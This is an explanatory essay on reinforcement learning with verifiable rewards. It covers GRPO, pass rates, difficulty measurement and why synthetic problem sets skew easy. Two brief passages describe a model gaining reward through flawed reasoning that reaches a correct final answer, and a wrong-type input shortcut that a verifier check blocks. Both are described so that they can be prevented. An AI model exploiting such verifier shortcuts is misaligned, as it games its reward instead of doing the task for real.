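# Difficulty distribution in synthetic reinforcement learning data and the risk of overfitting to easy problems

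## Reinforcement learning on generated problems, and the argument about easy ones

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem, the program marks the attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the right ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final number with the known answer or run code against tests.

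An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people compare pairs of answers and trains a second model to predict their preferences. According to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward is much less noisy when a checking program supplies it instead, but correct answers may be rare, so the hard part becomes finding one rather than working out what people want.

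RLVR needs many problems, and developers increasingly have models or programs write them. Problem sets made this way can contain far more easy problems than hard ones. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation*, a March 2026 paper from Meta's FAIR lab, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on such a set. The model improved on easy test problems but got worse on medium ones, and they suspected that the mix of difficulties in the training set was the cause.

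### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampling procedure picks one. A model given the same problem twice will therefore usually write two different solutions. One may be right and the other wrong, and RLVR depends on that variation.

A widely used algorithm for it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A GRPO step runs roughly as follows, in the account that Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives:

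1. The training program draws a batch of problems from the training set.
2. The model writes a group of complete attempts, or rollouts, at each problem. This is by far the slowest part, since the tokens come one after another. The program records the probability that the model gave to each token it chose.
3. A verifier, the program that decides whether an attempt is correct, marks each rollout 1 or 0.
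4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each rollout's mark. The difference is the rollout's advantage: how much better or worse it did than the other attempts at the same problem.
5. The algorithm updates the model, raising the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowering it for those with a negative one. A clip limits the step: once a token's probability has moved about 20 percent from its recorded value, the algorithm pushes it no further.

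The updated model then writes the rollouts for the next batch.

Suppose the model writes eight rollouts for one programming problem and six of them pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.75. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, and each wrong one has 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so with only two failures, training pushes each one down three times as strongly as it pushes each success up. Every token in a rollout shares that rollout's advantage, so if a solution is sound until a slip in its last line, training pushes down the correct tokens along with the mistake.

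Now suppose all eight pass. The average is 1, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Every advantage is also 0 when all eight fail. Both cases are called zero-variance groups, and they take as much computing time to produce as any other group.

Earlier algorithms trained a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt should score. Comparing a rollout with the average of its own group makes that network unnecessary. Verma points out that the group average also cancels out the difficulty of the problem, because all the rollouts in a group are attempts at the same one. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when most attempts fail than when most succeed.

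The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's marks, a step the example leaves out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, removed the division in a variant they named Dr. GRPO because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems, where the marks are nearly unanimous and the standard deviation is small. A third method, DAPO, discards groups whose standard deviation is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, treat all three methods as different ways of adjusting the same number. Sancaktar and colleagues used eight rollouts per problem and no division, so the arithmetic above matches their setup.

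### Pass rate, pass@k and policy entropy

The pass rate of a problem is the share of a model's rollouts on it that are correct. In the example it is 0.75. It depends on the model as well as the problem, since a stronger model would pass more often. A measured pass rate is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of rollouts. If the true rate is 0.75, eight rollouts give a standard error of about 0.15 and thirty-two give about 0.08. Sancaktar and colleagues tried eight when measuring their generated problems, found the estimates noisy, and settled on thirty-two.

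A related quantity, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made the measure standard when they introduced Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. They gave three example problems that Codex solved on a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula supplies the other columns:

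| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every number in a list | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decode a string scrambled in groups of three letters | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.99 |

On one attempt the third problem looks impossible for Codex. With a thousand attempts it is nearly certain to fall.

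Estimating pass@k takes some care. Putting a measured pass rate into the formula gives a biased answer, so Chen and colleagues instead take $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of k-attempt subsets of the n attempts that contain no correct attempt. For six correct out of eight, pass@2 is 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96, whereas the simple formula would give 0.94. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate exists with fewer than k attempts, so measuring pass@1000 without bias takes at least a thousand attempts per problem.

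Pass@k, averaged over a test set, is the share of problems that a model can solve within k tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses it to look for the limits of what a model can do. The share can be much higher at large k than at small k. Codex solved 28.8 percent of its test problems with one attempt each and 70.2 percent with a hundred.

The gap also matters for interpreting the results of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that if pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays flat, training has mainly shifted probability towards solutions the model could already find. If the model starts solving problems that it previously couldn't solve with the same large k, training has expanded the range of problems it can solve. Similarly, "worse on hard problems" can mean either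 that a model solves them less reliably or that it can no longer solve some of them even with many attempts.

Policy entropy measures how much variety training has to work with. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model's rule for choosing its next token. At one position, with probabilities $\pi(a)$ for the possible tokens $a$, the entropy is $-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. It is 0 when the model is certain of its next token and about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) when it is evenly split between two tokens. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines policy entropy as the average of this value over all positions in the model's rollouts.

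Entropy tends to fall fast. When Xu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, entropy started at about 0.25, roughly that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93% and 7%. It dropped sharply within the first 50 steps and soon approached zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. A model in that state writes much the same solution every time, so the solutions in a group tend to be all right or all wrong, and the model is unlikely to find a correct approach that it does not already tend to use.

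### How a generator makes problems

A synthetic problem is one that a model or a program wrote. The largest collections show that the line between synthetic and collected problems is blurry. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 post by a company that runs training infrastructure, announced about 365,000 tasks for AI agents, with about 198,000 in software engineering, 137,600 in web search and 28,600 in using a computer terminal. The largest component, with 83,519 tasks, consists of working software into which the dataset's makers injected bugs. Another comes from real code changes on GitHub. A third began as questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow, which language models then turned into tasks. The collection also includes a few human-made benchmarks.

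Prime Intellect validated many of the software tasks by checking that the reference solution passes the tests and that doing nothing fails them. One set shrank from 32,079 tasks to 6,275 after this and related filtering. These checks establish whether the grading works but do not measure how often a model can solve the task.

Sancaktar and colleagues built a generator that does measure that, and many such systems share its parts. It starts from a seed, which is existing material that keeps the problems varied. Their seeds were either 25 to 50 consecutive lines of open-source code or a solution to a real programming problem. A teacher model reads the seed and writes a new problem. In their main setting, the teacher writes a function, a hint in words about what it does, and several inputs, and the generator runs the function on them to get the correct outputs.

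A student model then receives the hint and some of the input-output pairs and must write a function that reproduces them. The verifier runs the function and scores it 1 only if every output matches, including those the student wasn't given. Finally, a filter removes malformed problems, near-duplicates, and problems the student solves almost always or almost never.

The teacher can revise each problem several times before filtering. It receives the student's pass rate and sample solutions, then makes the problem harder if the rate was above 0.65 or easier if it was zero. One seed was a short program about how many rolls of a die it takes to reach a total. The teacher first used it to write a problem about counting the combinations of dice that add up to a given number, which the student solved in seven of eight attempts. The teacher then limited the number of dice, and the student solved the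 new version in two of eight.

Sancaktar and colleagues used GPT-OSS 120B as both teacher and student, with high reasoning effort for the teacher and low effort for the student. The models they trained on the problems were different and smaller, at 8 and 32 billion parameters. A problem's recorded pass rate therefore measures its difficulty for the student, and the problem may be harder or easier for the trained model. They expected further gains from using the trained model as the student.

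### The argument about easy problems

Sancaktar and colleagues concluded that generated problems can compete with real ones as training material, but that the difficulty distribution "might need explicit curation to avoid overfitting on easy problems". A difficulty distribution is how the problems in a set are spread over pass rates or another measure of difficulty. The paper's closing discussion states more firmly that the distribution "requires explicit control".

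The reasoning behind the warning is scattered through the paper, but it comes apart into four premises.

1. *Generated problem sets are mostly easy.* Sancaktar and colleagues kept every problem with a pass rate between 0.01 and 0.97 without evening out the distribution, and ended up with a set that easier problems dominated.
2. *Easy problems supply much of the training signal.* The model already solves them often enough to earn rewards from the first step, while very hard problems return nothing but failures. On their account, very easy questions give early updates and then go on dominating training while entropy collapses.
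3. *What easy problems teach does not carry over to harder ones.* The early gains may reflect skill at simple types of problem, with little long-term benefit.
4. *Learning easy problems makes harder problems harder to learn.* Practice on easy problems may use up the variety in the model's attempts before it reaches the hard ones. There may also be interference, where the update that helps with one problem undoes or weakens what the model learns from another.

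If all four hold, a model trained on a large share of easy problems does worse on hard problems than it would have with a better mix.

The conclusion compares two training sets, so testing one model before and after training is not enough to confirm or refute it. Even if a model improves on hard problems after training on an easy-heavy set, another mix might have improved it more. The direct test is to train two copies of the same model on different mixes, with the same budget, and compare them on hard problems.

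Premises 3 and 4 also describe different kinds of loss. If training on easy problems merely fails to carry over to hard ones, it wastes computing time, but a developer who can train for longer still gets to the hard problems with a model no worse prepared for them. If premise 4 is also true, longer training is not a reliable fix, because the time spent on easy problems has left the model less able to learn the hard ones.

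## What difficulty means and how it is measured

Researchers judge a problem's difficulty in three ways. Some measure a property of the problem itself, such as the number of inference steps in its solution. Some use how well people do on it. Others have a model attempt it many times and record the pass rate. A problem can be easy by one measure and hard by another, so anyone who calls a generated set mostly easy needs to say which measure they mean.

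### Three kinds of difficulty

Structural difficulty is a property of the problem alone. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver works out which from their statements. A puzzle with $n$ characters has $2^n$ possible answers, so three characters give 8 and eight give 256. For arithmetic word problems, the program that writes them can set the number of inference steps in a solution. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a more general measure, the minimum number of computational steps that solve a problem. When a program writes the problems, recording structural difficulty takes no extra work because the program sets it. Structural difficulty is much less clear for an olympiad problem, where the count depends on what qualifies as a step and on whether anyone has found the shortest solution.

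Labels of how difficult a problem is for people come from school grades, contest ratings or expert judgement. MATH, a collection of competition problems used in many RLVR experiments, sorts its problems into five levels. Some labels are based on actual results. For example, one set of about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) has difficulty scores that its makers estimated from the performance of secondary school students. Newly generated problems have no record of human performance, and getting one would require finding people to solve them.

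A pass rate measures difficulty for one model, and it also depends on the prompt, the sampling temperature, the length limit and the verifier.

Only the pass rate of the model being trained matters for the training signal. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from an eight-character puzzle it always solves or a simple counting question it always gets wrong. Structural difficulty is more useful for studying whether skills carry over, since experimenters can train a model on short puzzles and test it on longer ones of the same kind.

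### Item response theory

A question looks easy if only strong students attempted it. Test designers deal with this through item response theory (IRT), which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $\beta$, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

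$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

If a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and 12% if it is two units lower. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain the recorded answers. If everyone has answered every question, the model ranks questions in the same order as their share of correct answers. IRT gives a different and better ranking when different test-takers have answered different questions.

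In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) treated language models as the students. From the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site for benchmark results, they collected answers from 4,354 to 5,870 models on each of six datasets. They sorted each dataset's questions into ten equal bins by difficulty. As a check, they tested two newer models that had not been used to estimate difficulty, and accuracy fell as the bins got harder.

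Kordi and colleagues also tried versions of IRT with more parameters, which can allow for guessing or for questions that even the best test-taker sometimes misses. These gave strange results. One version placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale, apparently because it could fit the failures with a low ceiling on success instead of high difficulty. The team went back to the Rasch model.

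The Rasch model gives each question a single difficulty, so the same questions should be hardest for any two models, and a stronger model can just answer harder ones. This limits the Rasch model's usefulness for training, because a developer also needs to know the weaknesses of the model being trained, which an average over thousands of other models can hide.

### Where the measures disagree

Kordi and colleagues examined a question, labeled third-grade science in its dataset, that asks what happens to a ball rolling along the ground when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The ball speeds up, but Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mixtral 8x7B all got this wrong, and the question landed in the hardest tenth for language models. A college-level question about an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another landed in the easiest tenth, and all three models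 correctly identified the enzyme as a transferase.

Such cases are common enough that the measures are only weakly related overall. Kordi and colleagues used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. School grades and expert ratings had little relation to IRT difficulty. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with IRT difficulty in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but −0.08 in MATH. The MATH result is weaker evidence because Kordi and colleagues used only the highest of the dataset's five levels, and a measure that separates level 1 from level 5 well may still fail to rank problems within level 5.

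Length is even easier to compute, but it predicts difficulty poorly. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) estimated pass rates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16,478 mathematics problems. Longer problems were slightly harder. The logarithm of a problem's length in tokens had a correlation of −0.209 with its pass rate, so length explained 4.36% of the variation. The paper also tested a score based on how strongly a problem activates 46 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that seem to matter for reasoning. After adjustment for length, this score had a correlation of 0.125 with the pass rate and explained 1.57% of the variation.

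Noisy pass rates explain some of this weakness, but not much of it. Chen, Jiao and colleagues used only four rollouts per problem, so every estimate had to be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the true pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, removing the noise would raise the 4.36% to about 6.5%.

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that human difficulty labels may also become a worse guide to what models find difficult as models improve. They studied GPT-OSS-20B on the AMC problems at three levels of reasoning effort. They trained probes, which are small models, to predict its success from its internal activations before it started to answer. The correlation between the predicted difficulty and the students' difficulty scores fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. This drop probably overstates the mismatch between human and model difficulty, because the probes also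 became less accurate at high effort. GPT-OSS-20B still wrote long solutions to problems that people find hard, even when it could reliably solve them.

### Sampling error

Measuring the pass rate directly avoids these mismatches but introduces sampling error. With a true pass rate $p$ and $n$ independent attempts, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so halving it takes four times as many attempts. For hard problems, the probability of seeing no successes, $(1-p)^n$, often matters more.

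| True pass rate | Standard error, 8 attempts | Standard error, 32 attempts | No success in 8 | No success in 32 | No success in 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 17% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 92% | 72% | 28% |

A model that solves a problem one time in twenty will usually fail eight attempts in a row. Eight straight failures are weak evidence that a problem is out of reach, because they are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any pass rate up to about 0.31. Thirty-two straight failures lower that limit to about 0.09.

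Sampling error also affects filters. With 32 attempts per problem, the cut-offs of 0.01 and 0.97 used by Sancaktar and colleagues remove exactly the problems the student never solved and those it always solved, since 31 out of 32 is just under 0.97. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.05 has a 19% chance of being removed, and one with a true pass rate of 0.99 has a 28% chance of being kept.

Noise also makes a difficulty distribution look wider than it is. If a developer measures 1,000 problems with eight attempts each, and every problem has a true pass rate of 0.5, about 145 will show a pass rate of 0.25 or less and another 145 will show 0.75 or more. The developer could then sort the set into easy, medium and hard problems and train on each group separately without varying the true difficulty at all. The average pass rate of the whole set is much more reliable, because the errors on individual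 problems largely cancel out.

### The "unlearnable" problems

Sampling error turned out to matter for one claim about hard problems. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) reported that some problems stay hard throughout training even though the model sometimes solves them and earns a reward. If so, a better mix of difficulties would do little to help the model learn those problems.

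In one study, a problem counted as hard if the model initially passed less than 10% of the time. A hard problem counted as unlearnable if the model solved it at least once during training but still passed less than 10% of 32 attempts once the model's validation score had stopped improving. Each model was trained three times, and a problem had to meet the definition in every run to be kept. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, 30% of hard problems were unlearnable, 26% were learnable, and 24% never produced a correct rollout in at least one of the runs. Two models with three billion parameters also had many unlearnable problems.

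Chen, He and Zhao tried to fix this by ensuring that every group contained a correct rollout and by loosening the limits on update size, but neither worked. They concluded that the models represent these problems poorly and that reinforcement learning has trouble correcting this. Their main evidence came from gradients, the directions in which training on each problem would change the model. Gradients from easy problems resembled one another, while those from unlearnable problems had little in common with each other or with the rest.

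In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 problems from MATH, training it five times. Under the original labels, the average reward on unlearnable problems did rise, by 0.042 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.112 for learnable problems and 0.380 for easy ones.

They then checked how consistently problems were classified as unlearnable by applying the definition to 292 problems with a measured pass rate of at most 0.1 in 128 attempts. Each of the five training runs on its own gave a group of 145 to 150 unlearnable problems. Combining all five runs by the original rule gave 74, but a small change to the rule gave 228.

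The original rule keeps a problem only if its pass rate stays below the threshold in every run and every run produces at least one correct rollout. Each extra run makes both conditions harder to meet, so with enough runs the rule would remove every problem. A problem with a pass rate just under 0.1 will eventually exceed the threshold by chance, and one with a pass rate near zero will eventually go a whole run without a success. The alternative rule removes a problem only if all five runs produced no correct rollout. This makes a large difference because never solving a problem in training is a poor guide to whether the model can solve it. Of the 218 problems that the original rule removed because a run had no correct rollout, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts.

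Most of the disagreement between runs came from chance in the measurement rather than from training. Chakma and colleagues measured the same fixed model twice, with 32 attempts per problem, and compared the two groups of problems that fell below the threshold. The groups had a Jaccard similarity (the number of problems in both groups divided by the number in either) of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for separately trained models. Remeasuring the same model therefore reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between separately trained models.

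They also estimated how many attempts per problem would make the labels repeatable. Two measurements should have a similarity of 0.63 with 8 attempts, 0.73 with 16, 0.80 with about 40, and 0.90 with about 242. To test the method, they fixed predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before collecting the data, and both results fell within the predicted ranges. These numbers apply to this model, dataset and threshold. A set with fewer problems near the threshold would need fewer attempts.

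The similarity also depends on how the attempts are used. It was 0.88 when all 128 attempts were pooled into one estimate, and 0.79 when they were split into four blocks of 32 and a problem had to fall below the threshold in all four.

The evidence from gradients is weaker, but still present, when every problem has the same number of correct rollouts. A hard problem usually has few correct rollouts to average over, so its gradient is noisier and looks less like any other. Gradients from easy problems were originally 2.33 times as similar to one another as those from unlearnable problems. With 11 correct rollouts per problem, the ratio fell to 1.54. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct rollouts for this comparison, and they were the easier ones, so 1.54 may not hold for the whole group.

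Some problems seem to improve about a third as fast as other hard problems, and nobody has explained why. Chakma and colleagues checked whether these problems improved slowly because they produced too few useful updates. On average they did produce fewer, but 22% of them produced at least as many as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. The correct rollouts may contain poor reasoning, as Chen, He and Zhao had found, but Chakma and colleagues couldn't test this because they hadn't saved the rollout text from training.

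Their replication used fewer problems, smaller batches and shorter training than the original, and it limited answers to 1,024 tokens instead of 5,120. Remeasuring with the longer limit changed the group no more than repeating the measurement did, but they did not retrain with the longer limit. Their objection to the labels rests on repeated measurements of a fixed model, so it is stronger than their evidence on how fast performance on the problems improves.

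Noisy labels also don't necessarily ruin training. Chakma and colleagues removed problems using two versions of the rule and trained models on the rest. One version removed 5% of the usable training signal and the other removed 28%, yet accuracy on new problems differed by less than one percentage point. The experiment was too small to establish that the two were equally good. Still, a rough pass rate may be good enough for choosing training problems even when it is too rough to show whether a particular problem is beyond a model.

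### When the pass rate misleads

More attempts reduce sampling error, but they don't help if the pass rate measures the wrong thing.

Length limits often make problems look harder than they are, because the verifier marks a rollout wrong if it is cut off before the model gives its answer. When Chakma and colleagues tried a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 79% of its rollouts contained no answer that the verifier could read. The pass rates reflected the limit more than the difficulty of the problems, so Chakma and colleagues excluded the model from their evidence. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that such problems usually cause little trouble in training, because the model learns to write shorter solutions. To find problems that are hard for other reasons, they allowed up to 32,000 tokens and as many as 128 attempts.

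A wrong reference answer can make an easy problem look impossible, because a model that solves it correctly every time scores zero. If a mistaken rollout matches the wrong reference, training reinforces the mistake. Sancaktar and colleagues get their reference outputs by running the teacher's function, which rules out calculation errors, but the teacher's hint could still describe a different function from the one the teacher wrote. Chen, He and Zhao had Gemini 2.5 Pro check the answers to some extra mathematics problems that GPT-5 wrote. Problems with a pass rate of zero especially need such a check before anyone treats them as hard.

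Guessing makes multiple-choice questions look easier than they are. A model that guesses evenly among four options will pass about 25% of the time. In a group of eight attempts, it will get at least one right 90% of the time, so the group will usually contain both successes and failures, and GRPO will reward the lucky guesses. If a model either solves the question or guesses evenly among the four options, a pass rate of 0.4 means that it solves the question only 20% of the time.

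A model can also reach the right answer to an open-ended question by luck. One of Chen, He and Zhao's examples asks for the volume of the region defined by $|x+y+z|+|x+y-z|\le 8$ with no negative coordinates. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, so its volume is 32. Qwen2.5-0.5B treated the region as a square of area 256, multiplied by one eighth, and also got 32. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives this response full marks. The pass rate then overstates what the model can do, and training reinforces reasoning that will fail on other problems.

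Programming tasks can be designed to block some shortcuts. In one type of task from Sancaktar and colleagues, the model must find an input that makes a test fail. Passing text to a function that expects a number would often work, so a preliminary check rejects inputs of the wrong type. Without that check, the pass rate would partly measure how often the model finds this shortcut.

A pass rate can also be accurate for the student but wrong for the trained model, when the two are different models. If the trained model is simply weaker than the student, the Rasch model predicts how much lower its pass rates will be. If the trained model's ability is two units lower, a problem that the student passes 90% of the time has a pass rate of 55% for the trained model, one at 50% falls to 12%, and one at 20% falls to 3%. A set that is mostly easy for the student could therefore be close to ideal for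 the trained model. The filter could also discard useful problems, because the trained model might still have learned from some that the student always solves.

Measuring a sample of problems with both models would reveal a shift like this, and the developer could then correct for it. If different problems are hard for the two models, no single correction will work. How much they differ has to be measured for each pair of models. In Sancaktar and colleagues' experiments, the order of difficulty carried over at least roughly, because the problems that were hard for the student also gave the trained 8-billion-parameter model few rewards.

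Even if the student and the trained model start out identical, they diverge during training. A gain of two units of ability raises a pass rate of 12% to 50%, and one of 50% to 88%. The second problem would still be labeled medium if the labels were made before training. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, found a related change inside a model during GRPO training. Its activations came to predict human difficulty ratings better and ratings derived from language models worse. They took this as a sign that automated estimates go out of date as models improve. Human ratings don't go out of date in this way, but they never closely matched the trained model's pass rate.

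### Cheaper estimates

Keeping pass rates current by resampling every problem takes a lot of compute. Four rollouts for each of the 16,478 problems in *CircuitLens* came to 65,912 generated solutions. Thirty-two rollouts per problem would have required 527,296, and the resulting pass rates would have applied to the model at only one point in training.

A probe needs only one pass through the text of the problem, without generating a solution. On the AMC problems, the probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained reached a correlation of 0.64 with the pass rates of two Qwen2.5-Math models, compared with 0.27 for question length. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation was 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 0.40 at high effort. Part of the gap between the Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B may come from the labels, which were based on 50 rollouts per problem for the Qwen models and only five for GPT-OSS-20B.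 For each Qwen model, Lugoloobi and colleagues needed 50 rollouts on each of 800 problems, or 40,000 in total, before they could predict the rest. A developer would have to repeat some of these rollouts whenever training had changed the model enough to make the probe inaccurate.

Estimating difficulty from earlier training records takes almost no extra compute, since the rollouts already exist. A method called MoPPS keeps a separate running estimate for each problem and updates it whenever the problem comes up. This works poorly for problems that rarely come up, and a large generated set may contain many of those. In *CircuitLens*, 1,000 training steps on the full set of about 17,000 problems reached only 5.8% of them, so the rest would have had no record.

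A learned predictor can fill in the gaps. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, trained a small model, GPS, on the results from all problems so far. If the trained model has recently started to solve one kind of geometry problem, GPS can raise its estimates for similar problems that the model hasn't yet attempted. They compared the total training time for two models when different methods chose the problems:

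| Method | Where the difficulty estimate comes from | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | No estimate | 16 hours | 40 hours |
| MoPPS | Past results on the same problem | 17 hours | 42 hours |
| GRESO | Past results on the same problem | 27 hours | 53 hours |
| PCL | A language model's prediction | 17 hours | 50 hours |
| GPS | A small model trained on all past results | 16 hours | 49 hours |
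| Dynamic sampling | New rollouts on extra problems | 30 hours | 77 hours |

GPS used up to 69% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling, which generates rollouts for more problems than it needs and discards the zero-variance groups. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 56.5% for both methods with the smaller model, and 67.4% for GPS against 67.0% for dynamic sampling with the larger one. The hours include the training itself, so they don't isolate the time each estimate takes. Qu, Wang and colleagues attribute the extra time that GPS took over uniform sampling to longer solutions, and say that running the predictor took almost no time.

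Its predictions were less reliable on kinds of problem far from those in its training data, which could be a drawback if a generator keeps producing new kinds. All of these methods also learn from the verifier's marks, so when a problem has a wrong reference answer, a good predictor will correctly forecast a pass rate near zero, and the developer will still mistake the problem for a hard one.

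## Why generated problem sets are often mostly easy

The first premise is that generated problem sets are mostly easy. Sancaktar and colleagues published the difficulty distribution of one large set, which they used to compare training schedules. It has 24,967 problems in four bins:

| Label | Pass rate | Problems | Share of problems | Share if pass rates were evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
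| Easy | 0.85–0.97 | 10,000 | 40% | 14% |
| Easy-medium | 0.61–0.85 | 7,479 | 30% | 28% |
| Medium | 0.26–0.61 | 5,268 | 21% | 40% |
| Hard | 0.10–0.26 | 2,220 | 9% | 18% |

Compared with an even spread, the easiest bin holds almost three times as many problems and the hardest about half as many. Seven in ten problems have a pass rate above 0.61, even though the teacher had instructions to make a problem harder whenever the student passed more than 65% of the time. Those instructions affect only the next version of a problem, and the easier version can stay in the set.

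The full distribution could be more or less skewed than this. The easiest bin has exactly 10,000 problems, which suggests a cap, so the generator may have produced more easy problems than the table shows. The table also stops at a pass rate of 0.10, but the filter kept problems down to 0.01, so some of the hardest are missing.

The pass rates were measured on the student, GPT-OSS 120B at low reasoning effort, and the same problems may have been much harder for the smaller models trained on them.

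Generated problem sets can also have too many problems at both ends of the difficulty range. In *SwS*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) took four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and had Llama 3.3 70B write competition-level problems on topics where each model was weak. They then measured each model's pass rates. Only about 35% of the problems had pass rates between 0.25 and 0.75. The two largest groups were problems that the model always solved and problems that it never solved.

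The results skewed more towards easy problems when a model wrote its own. A Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters solved nearly half of its own problems on every attempt. *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025) reports a similar tendency in generated multiple-choice questions about images, which it describes as often relatively easy. The model chosen for training could already solve many of them.

### What a teacher can write

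A generated problem needs an answer that a verifier can check. If the teacher gets that answer by solving the problem, it can't reliably supply answers to problems beyond its ability. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this a capacity ceiling in *CoDiQ*. They had models make simple problems harder over up to eight rounds, then scored the hardest version that another model still judged solvable. When the models were simply asked for harder problems, the average score out of 100 was 26 for Qwen3-0.6B, 53 for Qwen3-32B and 69 for the much larger GLM-4.6. The scores rank problems against one another, partly by a language model's judgement, so they can't be converted into pass rates.

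A teacher can exceed the ceiling when a problem is easier to write than to solve. Sancaktar and colleagues' teacher, for example, only has to write a function, which the student must then reconstruct from its outputs. Their problem set was still mostly easy, so the ceiling can't be the whole explanation.

The source problems often limit difficulty too. *SAND-Math* (Manem, Brahma et al., 2025) points out that several well-known methods rewrite problems from GSM8K and MATH, and that the new problems are rarely harder than the originals. *QueST* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2025) notes that earlier generators were fixed models prompted for new problems. Those models had not been trained to produce hard problems rather than easy ones.

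### Longer problems that are no harder

A teacher model asked for a harder problem often writes a longer one instead. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, the task is to count the subsequences of a list of numbers that have an odd sum. A subsequence is what remains after deleting zero or more numbers from the list. A short program can do this in one pass through the list by keeping count of the odd-sum and even-sum subsequences so far.

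The first revision added conditions on the subsequence's length and on the remainder when its sum is divided by 3. The program then needed 12 running counts instead of two, and the automatic assessment rated the problem harder.

The second revision had five conditions. The sum had to be odd, leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The length had to be even and leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. The three conditions on the sum are equivalent to requiring a remainder of 7 when it is divided by 30, and the last condition already guarantees an even length. The program now needs 120 counts, but the method is the same, and the difficulty was assessed as unchanged.

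A third revision would have needed 18,480 counts. It failed a separate solvability check because the program would take too long on long lists and the answer for short lists would almost always be zero.

Peng and colleagues classified about 39,000 failed revisions. Two thirds were unsolvable, and one third (12,916) were easier than the previous version, typically because of looser constraints, smaller numbers or missing conditions.

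Some added text doesn't make a problem harder. One problem that Liang and colleagues rejected for poor quality was more than 100 words long, but it only required counting the ways to paint ten houses in three colors if neighboring houses must differ and one end house is red. Each of the other nine houses has two possible colors, so the answer is $2^9 = 512$.

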